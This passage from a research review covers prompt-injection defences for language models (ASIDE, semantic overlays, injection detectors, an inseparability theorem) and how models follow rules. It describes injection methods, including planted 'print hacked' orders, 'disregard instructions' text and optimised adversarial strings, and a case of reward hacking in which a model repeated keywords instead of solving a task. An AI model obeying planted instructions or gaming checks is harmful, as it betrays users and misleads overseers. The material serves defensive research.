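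(*x*₁, *x*₂) → (−*x*₂, *x*₁)

A word with the vector (3, 1) gets the vector (−1, 3) when it is data. The new vector has the same length as the old one and is at right angles to it, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to learn, but the model still needs fine-tuning to use it. In tests of eight angles on Qwen3 8B, 90 degrees gave the highest separation.

Six base models were fine-tuned on about 52,000 ordinary instructions that contained no attacks. The table compares ASIDE with ISE and with a version that used delimiters and a prompt explaining which part was data. Injection success is how often a model obeyed an order, placed at the end of the data, to print "hacked".

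| Model | Separation, delimiters | Separation, ISE | Separation, ASIDE | Injection success, delimiters | Injection success, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 44.3% | 43.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 45.3% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 60.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 47.0% | 8.1% |

ASIDE raised separation in all six models, by 12 to 44 percentage points, while ISE gave no consistent gain. ASIDE usually reduced ability only slightly. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, it stayed within three points of the delimiter version, though it scored below ISE in every model. The largest gain in separation, in Mistral 7B, is the least convincing because utility also fell, from 45% to 25%. In a model that answered probes at random, that drop alone would raise separation by 20 points.

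Better separation did not reliably improve resistance to attack. With ASIDE, Llama 3.1 8B reached 83% separation, the highest in the table, but injection success fell only from 43% to 41%. Qwen3 8B had lower separation and resisted injection far better. The separation test puts a harmless question in the data, while the injection test uses text that imitates a completed answer or tells the model to disregard its instructions. On a second benchmark, with malicious instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other texts, ASIDE reduced average attack success across the six models from 15% to 5%. For attacks written by the user, it reduced success by about nine percentage points on two benchmarks and made little or no difference on two others.

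### What the rotation changes inside the model

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues trained linear probes to tell instruction tokens from data tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. In half the examples, the data was itself an instruction taken from another example, so the probes couldn't rely on meaning alone. With delimiters alone, the probes worked well only after several layers. With ASIDE, they were 100% accurate from the start, as expected, because the rotation changes the vectors before the first layer. The results in later layers are more informative. ASIDE kept the highest accuracy there, while ISE, which also started at 100%, fell to about the level of the delimiter version.

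This result is odd by the geometric standard of the toy model. ISE is a purely additive code for the source because it shifts every word by the same vector. ASIDE shifts different words by different vectors, such as (−4, 2) for (3, 1) and (−3, −1) for (1, 2). ASIDE's code nevertheless lasted better, so later layers won't necessarily preserve a mark that is additive at the input.

The researchers also trained a classifier to separate the instructions in ordinary examples from the material they applied to, in order to find a direction that represents "this text is an instruction". This direction was active on 39% of the tokens of probes placed in the data in the delimiter version, and on 15% with ASIDE. The comparison somewhat favours ASIDE, because the material in its training examples was rotated and the classifier could learn to detect the rotation itself.

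An intervention gives stronger evidence. When the researchers replaced the rotated embeddings of a probe instruction in the data with ordinary ones, and changed nothing else, the model followed the instruction almost twice as often. The words were the same in both runs, so the rotation that marks them as data must have caused the difference.

This result also shows why studies of rule vectors cannot settle whether a model separates instructions from data. The model can form an instruction vector for "answer in JSON" from a sentence on a web page as easily as from one in the system message. An abstract rule could help an attacker, because a rule that applies to any content will also apply to whatever the user has asked the model to process. The model can resist injection only if later layers combine the rule with information about its source.

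### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Developers can also keep the architecture and change the training data. In structured-prompt training, each example has separate, marked slots for the instruction and the data. Some examples have an instruction planted in the data, and the correct answer ignores it. After Wu and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B this way with delimiters, attacks like those in training succeeded less than 1% of the time, down from 49%. When they put the planted text at the beginning of the data as well as the end, the success rate rose to 17%, which suggests that the model had partly learned where attacks occur. Adding role vectors reduced this to 10%. Ordinary answers were about as good as before.

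Preference training gives the model two answers to the same prompt, one that does only the legitimate task and one that obeys the planted instruction, and makes the first more likely. In the 2024 study of separation, Zverev and colleagues used this method on seven open models. Average separation rose from 38% to 96%, but average utility fell from 68% to 50%.

Penman compared several defences on Qwen3.5-9B using the same training data. Penman's proposed design, a semantic overlay, does not change the model's weights. The application marks the untrusted text, and a small network at every layer except the first adds a learned correction to the residual stream at the marked tokens. TensorTrust consists of human-written attacks against a system prompt meant to keep an access code secret, and AlpacaFarm here means four fixed kinds of injection.

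| Defence | Separation | Utility | TensorTrust attacks that succeed | AlpacaFarm attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 92.5% | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| Fine-tuning with special tokens around the data | 98.1% | 68.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Preference training | 95.4% | 14.7% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| One learned vector per layer | 98.4% | 92.9% | 13.1% | 2.9% |
| Semantic overlay | 98.8% | 93.1% | 6.4% | 0.5% |

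The preference-trained model's 95% separation is much less impressive given its 15% utility, because a model with that utility would reach 85% separation by ignoring probes at random. Penman found that the fine-tuned models ignored the extra question even when it was among the trusted instructions. They seem to have learned another shortcut, ignoring a second request wherever it appears instead of using its source. Preference training need not reduce utility this much, however. Meta-SecAlign, a published version for Llama 3.1 8B, reached 98% separation with 79% utility, though 43% of TensorTrust attacks still succeeded, compared with 4% for the overlay on the same model.

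Adding one learned vector per layer scored nearly as well as the overlay on separation. This method is close to ordinary steering applied only to the marked text. ISE adds its vector only at the input, which may be one reason it did so much worse in the ASIDE experiments. But the number of layers may not be the main reason, because Penman's training examples contained planted instructions and those in the ASIDE experiments did not. Penman's planted instructions also resemble the separation test, which inflates the scores of every trained defence in the table.

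Attacks that adapt to the defence succeed much more often than fixed ones. When another model rewrote the injections to get past the overlay, 11% succeeded. An attacker who could use the weights to search for effective token strings succeeded on 72% of 50 items. Training the overlay further against such strings reduced this to 14%.

### Detecting a change of task

An application can also leave the model unchanged and watch for signs that outside text has changed what it is doing. Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues proposed a method in 2024 that compares the model's activations before and after it reads the data. In general terms, a detector of this kind takes the difference

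δ = (state after the instructions and the data) − (state after the instructions alone)

and classifies it. Harmless data should change the state only by adding material for the original task, while an injected instruction should also add a new task. The difference contains the topic of the data as well, so the detector has to work on topics it has not seen, just like a probe for an abstract rule.

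Later work suggests that such signals have uses beyond detection. Ye and colleagues' role probes could rank injections by how likely the model was to obey them. CounterSteer, a 2026 method that Penman describes, subtracts a single extracted direction from the model's states at tool outputs.

A detector that checks only for the presence of a new instruction will also flag text that the model correctly doesn't follow. False alarms matter because attacks are rare. If one page in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 99% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. Some data should also change the task, such as when a user asks a model to follow the steps in a document.

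### Whether perfect prevention is possible

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can guarantee protection in a model that processes instructions and data in the same way. Their standard concerns decisions such as whether to refuse, use a tool or write to memory. These decisions may depend on what untrusted text means, but not on how it is encoded. If *u* and *u′* have the same meaning, then for any trusted instructions *s*,

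decision(*s*, *u*) = decision(*s*, *u′*)

A model breaks this rule if it refuses a harmful request but complies when the user adds a meaningless string of characters. Attackers have found strings that work on many models.

One is that untrusted text reaches the computation behind these decisions. Formally, some state that influences a decision gives the untrusted tokens a total attention weight greater than zero. This is true of almost any useful transformer, since a model that never attended to the user's text could not answer questions about it. But untrusted text can influence a model without causing it to fail. In Pant and colleagues' own test, five kinds of injection changed the length and framing of answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, yet both models refused every time.

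The argument also assumes that the model can recover the source of a text only from its shared representations, and that those for trusted and untrusted text overlap. With equal numbers of each, the lowest possible error in telling them apart is

error = ½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two distributions do not overlap at all and 0 if they are identical. For single embeddings the overlap is certain, because "write" has the same embedding in a system message and on a web page. In later layers, where the state also reflects context and position, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap. Their supporting measurements compare system prompts with user messages, so they mix the source of a text with its style, and they use a distance that cannot show whether the distributions overlap. The overlap could also be very small. If TV were 0.999, the error would be 0.05%.

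The remaining premise is that a meaning can be encoded in infinitely many ways, or at least far too many to train on, and that only training on a finite sample makes the model treat these encodings alike. Good behaviour on the sample therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest. The proof's last step is the conclusion that the model must fail somewhere, which does not follow. A model that attends to the user's text but bases every decision about tools on the system message alone would meet all three premises and never break the rule. Pant and colleagues make further assumptions that exclude such a model, but they state that the main result does not need them.

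The theorem is therefore best understood as a limit on guarantees. It doesn't predict how often a model fails on ordinary inputs, and Pant and colleagues accept that some defences work much better than others. Still, average failure rates are a poor measure of safety when an attacker chooses the inputs. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The overlay's results show the same problem. The overlay stopped nearly all the fixed injections but far fewer of those an attacker had optimised against it.

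Pant and colleagues say that the theorem does not apply to ASIDE because it gives instructions and data different embeddings. This removes the overlap at the input, and an attacker cannot write text that undoes the rotation. But their condition for exemption is a source tag that survives every layer and that attention cannot alter. ASIDE rotates the data embeddings only once, then passes them through the same layers as the instructions. Untrusted text can still affect the model's decisions, and the model still has to learn from a finite sample how to treat rotated text. Probing results show that the mark left by the rotation persists in practice, but the design does not guarantee this. The injections that still succeed against ASIDE also show that a model can have reliable information about a text's source and fail to use it.

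The designs that clearly fall outside the theorem place a barrier between untrusted text and the decision, for instance by having a separate program decide whether a tool may be used. Even then, separating instructions from data does not make the data trustworthy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt the inputs an agent gives its tools even if the agent follows no outside instructions. For example, an assistant paying an invoice may ignore every command in the document and still send the money to a false account number printed on it.

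## Whether compliance carries over to new rules and new content

A model can correctly recognise that an instruction comes from its user and still fail to follow it, so behaviour offers another test of how models handle rules. If a model represented rules abstractly and obeyed them all through one mechanism, training on some rules should improve compliance with others, and compliance should not depend on the content. If it had instead learned separate skills, training should help mainly with rules that use the same skills, and compliance should depend on how familiar the content is.

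Whether a model follows a new rule doesn't clearly show whether it represents rules abstractly. Obeying "make every third word French" requires counting and translating as well as understanding the rule. A model that represents this rule perfectly may still lose count, so failure is only weak evidence that it has no abstract representation of the rule. Success is also ambiguous, because a model with a large enough collection of specific skills will be able to follow many rules that look new.

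### Training that contains no instructions

Developers usually teach a base model to follow instructions by fine-tuning it on pairs of requests and good answers. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found that more limited training can also produce instruction following. They fine-tuned two base models on 1,030 varied answers with the requests removed, and in separate runs on a single narrow task. A language model judge then compared each model's answers to new requests with those of the same base model trained on the full pairs. The table shows how often the judge preferred the model with the limited training, where equal quality would give 50%.

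| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Varied answers, no requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems answered a question about the names of US states in ordinary prose. The chess-trained models were the exception and answered almost everything with a chess game.

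The habits the models learned in training depended on content. The maths-trained model used its training data's notation when a request resembled a maths problem. For most other requests, its answers showed only a trace of that notation, such as four hash signs and a number at the end. The ability to answer those requests must therefore have come from pretraining.

In a further experiment supporting this, Hewitt and colleagues multiplied Llama 2's next-word probabilities by those of a small hand-written program. The program made the answer more likely to end as it grew longer, changed the probability of 15 words by fixed amounts, and penalised repetition. It did not use the content of the request, yet the combination won 24.4% of comparisons.

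Base models also ranked the right answer to a request above the answer to a different request about as often as instruction-tuned models did (80% and 77% of the time, respectively, for Llama 2). A model can easily pass this test without representing a rule, because any text that mentions tiramisu makes a tiramisu recipe more likely than an essay on kickball. A harder test would use two texts about tiramisu, only one of which is a recipe.

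Base models can evidently already match requests with suitable answers, and both views can explain this. The models could have an abstract mechanism for carrying out requests, or a huge store of skills learned from ordinary text. Hewitt and colleagues note that recipe requests are absent from the poetry-trained model's fine-tuning data but not from its pretraining data. The answers were also judged only on general quality. Rules that a program can check and that few documents happen to follow are a stricter test.

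### Rules left out of training

IFEval has 25 kinds of rule, and by 2025 some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark with 58 new kinds of rule, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. The researchers conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's rules. But they also chose the new rules to be challenging, so the gap between the benchmarks reflects difficulty as well as novelty.

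Their training experiments separate the two better. They used reinforcement learning, with a program that rewarded answers that met the stated rules. The training rules were IFEval's own and 29 others, none of them in IFBench. The table gives accuracy for Tülu 3 8B, an open model based on Llama 3.1. The last four columns are categories of IFBench rules.

| | IFEval | IFBench | Counting | Format | Words | Sentences |
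|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1% | 25.5% | 45.3% | 35.2% | 7.0% | 13.3% |
| After | 92.2% | 44.6% | 53.1% | 64.3% | 48.1% | 36.7% |

Compliance did carry over to new rules, as we would expect if models used a common mechanism to follow them. But the gains were very uneven, and Pyatkin and colleagues had designed the 29 extra rules to teach skills that models lacked, including counting, copying and formatting. Practice at formatting can help a model follow a new rule about format without any general mechanism for obedience. Gains on familiar rules also don't guarantee gains on new ones. In a run that compared training methods, the same starting model reached 89.7% on IFEval but only 30.6% on IFBench.

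Part of the improvement probably came from a general tendency to put the rule ahead of the task, which would raise scores on many new rules without improving the model's grasp of any of them. One trained model responded to a maths problem about a flower shop by repeating the required keywords instead of solving it. Tülu's AlpacaEval score for answer quality fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. When the researchers added a reward for quality, AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6% but IFBench dropped to 30%, leaving about a quarter of the original gain. That run may also have been shorter, which would account for some of the loss. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, a 2026 paper, describes a training method meant to correct this tendency. A judge preferred its answers to those of Pyatkin's method in 71% of comparisons, and another 14% were ties.

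In one smaller experiment, the limits in training and testing came from separate ranges. For example, a model might train on "at most N sentences" with N between 20 and 40, then be tested with N between 1 and 20. This consistently gave lower scores than training on the test range. The result is weak evidence against abstract rules. A model with an abstract rule should be able to apply it to any number, but a limit of 40 gives the model little reason to learn anything, since many answers have fewer than 20 sentences anyway.

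In the other experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues left one category of IFEval rules out of training at a time. Leaving out length or keyword rules hurt performance most, while leaving out rules about capital letters or easily detected formats made little difference. But Tülu was already better at capital letters (83%) and formats (94%) than at keywords (79%) and length (69%), so it had less to learn about the first two. The results may therefore not mean that some rules transfer better than others.

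Scores on IFBench have since risen considerably. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking organization, lists a best score of 83.3%, for Grok 4.3. The benchmark's rules and checking programs have been public since 2025, so these scores no longer show how well models follow unfamiliar rules. On *ComplexIF* (2026), a newer benchmark that spreads several rules over a conversation, seven open-weight models reached only 46–67% of their IFBench accuracy. Their rankings on the two benchmarks correlated at 0.82. Either a general ability to follow rules or differences in overall capability would produce that correlation.

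Another approach is to train on the parts of rules. *ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes each rule by its scope (say, every paragraph), its target (the number of words) and its range (at most 50). The researchers recombined these parts to generate about 17,000 training prompts. Training on them improved small Qwen3 models both on the researchers' own test and on public benchmarks, most of all on rules that govern only part of an answer. But the researchers used every compatible combination of categories, so their test can't show whether a model can follow a combination left out of training. Withholding some combinations would be the behavioural counterpart of Cole and colleagues' experiment with people.

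### Whether the gains come from attention

In *MulDimIF*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked what this kind of training changes inside a model. They trained six models on 7,906 prompts with checkable rules. The models improved on IFEval and on a benchmark of longer conversations, even though every training prompt was a single request. These benchmarks share several kinds of rule with the training data, including length limits and required keywords, so the result is better evidence of transfer to new prompts than to new rules.

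The researchers attribute the gains mainly to the attention modules, whose weights changed most in relative terms. In a few example prompts, the words that state a rule, such as "5 words", also had more influence on the output after training. Better attention to such words would help with any rule, but it would not supply a missing skill such as counting.

But the weights that change most are not necessarily the ones that improve compliance. In Sun and colleagues' weight-copying experiments, early neurons mattered more than the attention heads whose activity had made them look important. Ye, Huang and colleagues did not run a comparable test. They could do so by restoring the original attention weights and measuring how much of the gain in compliance disappears.

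### Rules that agree with the default

A rule can show compliance only if it requires something different from what the model does by default. Suppose a coding agent runs the tests after 95% of its edits without being asked. If a developer adds a rule that requires this and the agent still does it 95% of the time, it may have ignored the rule. If the rule instead forbids running the tests and the agent obeys 95% of the time, the rule must have changed its behaviour, because without the rule it would skip the tests after only 5% of its edits.

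In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 12 frontier models on 60 multi-turn coding tasks, scoring 256 rules one at a time. To find the defaults, they reran tasks on nine models with the rule withheld and labelled a rule when at least five of the nine agreed. Where this evidence was missing, they used older labels, some of unknown origin. Accuracy over all rules ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%. Every model's accuracy was lower on rules that went against the default than on all rules, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points (5.8 on average).

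The difference is larger than these figures show, because "all rules" includes the rules against the default, which supplied 52% of the verdicts. Accuracy on those rules was about 12 points (5.8/0.48) lower than on the other 48%. A language model took part in 87% of the verdicts, and a second judge agreed with it on only 62% of a small sample. Still, the gap also appeared for all 12 models among rules checked only by a program. The two groups contain different rules, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. Comparing how often a model satisfies each rule when given the rule and when not would remove that problem.

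The gap is weaker evidence against abstract rules than it may seem. In Cohen and colleagues' model of the Stroop effect, the signal for "name the colour" is the same for every colour, yet the habit of reading still interferes. In a language model, either a content-independent rule that competes with habits or a set of skills that are strongest on familiar behaviour would produce the same pattern. *Absurd World* (2026) reports similar failures on small tasks whose explicit rules contradict what a model has learned to expect, and cites earlier work in which models stated a rule correctly and then broke it.

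Content can also affect whether a model obeys. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), Gemini's compliance depended on the size of a fine, while Grok and DeepSeek complied much less when the rule used a weaker verb, such as "recommended", instead of an outright command. Three other models complied almost fully whatever the verb. The effect of the fine clearly shows that Gemini's behaviour was not independent of content, but the model might represent the rule identically in each case and weigh it against different stakes. The effect of the verb is harder to classify, since "recommended" may legitimately leave the choice open.

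Huang and colleagues also tested which of two opposing rules models follow when the rules appear in different parts of an agent's input. In 916 runs with nine older models, rules in system prompts, project files and user requests tied for the highest precedence, followed by rules in tool descriptions and then rules in descriptions of skills, which are reusable sets of instructions. If later text always took precedence, user requests would have ranked first alone. The pilot used only four conflicts, all about style, and only six of the nine models showed exactly this order when analysed separately. Still, the results suggest that a rule's source affects compliance in ways that position alone can't explain, as in conflicts between system and user messages.

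### Several rules at once

If a model follows each of ten rules 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it follows all ten in

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or 60% of cases. A fall in overall success as rules accumulate is therefore no sign that the rules interfere with one another. In *MulDimIF*, average accuracy over 18 models fell from 81% on prompts with one or two rules to 37% on prompts with four to eight. Taking the midpoints, 1.5 and 6, independence alone would predict 0.81⁴, or 43%, so it accounts for most of that fall.

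Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested independence more carefully by attaching between one and ten compatible rules to the same writing tasks. For each model, they predicted how often it would follow all the rules by multiplying its success rates on each rule alone. The prediction missed the true rate by an average of 21 percentage points with five rules and 34 with ten. The rules interfered with each other: models followed individual rules less often when given several together. This would not happen if every rule had its own vector and later layers used each vector independently, so that account is wrong, at least for the models of 2024 and early 2025 in the study.

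The interference may have causes other than how the model represents the rules. Harada and colleagues ran a similar test with Python programs, where Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when this was the only rule, but 20% of the time with five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%. Two of the other rules added prose to the program by requiring a copy of the MIT licence and written descriptions of functions. A model could represent all six rules perfectly and still break the length limit by leaving the licence's long sentences on single lines. Another possibility is that the rules compete for limited capacity, which is how Duncan explains goal neglect in people. The extra rules had little effect on the underlying task, since the programs passed their functional tests about as often with six style rules as with one.

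A second calculation by Harada and colleagues gives better evidence about a common mechanism. They multiplied the rates at which models followed each rule when the other rules were also present. The result was within 4 points of the actual rate of following all the rules together with five rules, and within 2 points with ten. Failures on different rules are therefore close to independent, once we account for models following each rule less often when others are present.

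A strong compliance signal that varied from prompt to prompt would make them cluster. Suppose the signal is strong on 80% of prompts, where the model follows each rule 95% of the time, and weak on the rest, where it follows each 45% of the time. The average rate is 85%, and multiplying it for five rules gives 44%. The true rate of following all five would be

0.8 × 0.95⁵ + 0.2 × 0.45⁵ ≈ 0.62

because most of the failures fall on the same prompts. An 18-point discrepancy like this would stand out against the 4 points that Harada and colleagues found. Rules that compete with one another could hide some clustering, but the result fits a collection of skills better than a dominant common signal, as does the poor transfer of probes between rules.

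Models do not seem to become less compliant with rules over a conversation of moderate length. *ComplexIF* found that conversation length had no effect on compliance between 4 and 10 user turns, and that compliance did not consistently decline with the number of turns since the user stated a rule. This is consistent with the fact that a transformer can still access the text of the instruction. But long sets of rules remain difficult even for late-2026 models. Claude Opus 5.5 has the top score, 52.3%, on a benchmark from the data company Surge AI in which agents must work under a corporate policy handbook. The tasks also involve long sequences of tool use, so the rules are not the only source of difficulty.

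Written reasoning helps models follow new rules and follow many rules at once. In Harada and colleagues' tests, models that reason before answering did better than comparable models that don't, and DeepSeek-R1 went through the rules one by one as it planned its answer. In Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5 7B reached 53.7% on IFBench when they trained the base model with a format that encourages reasoning, and 45.9% when they started from the post-trained version with its usual format. By listing the rules and checking each in turn, a model can follow a rule that is new to it, provided it has the skills to carry the rule out. It can do this in its written reasoning even if no single internal signal tracks compliance with every rule.
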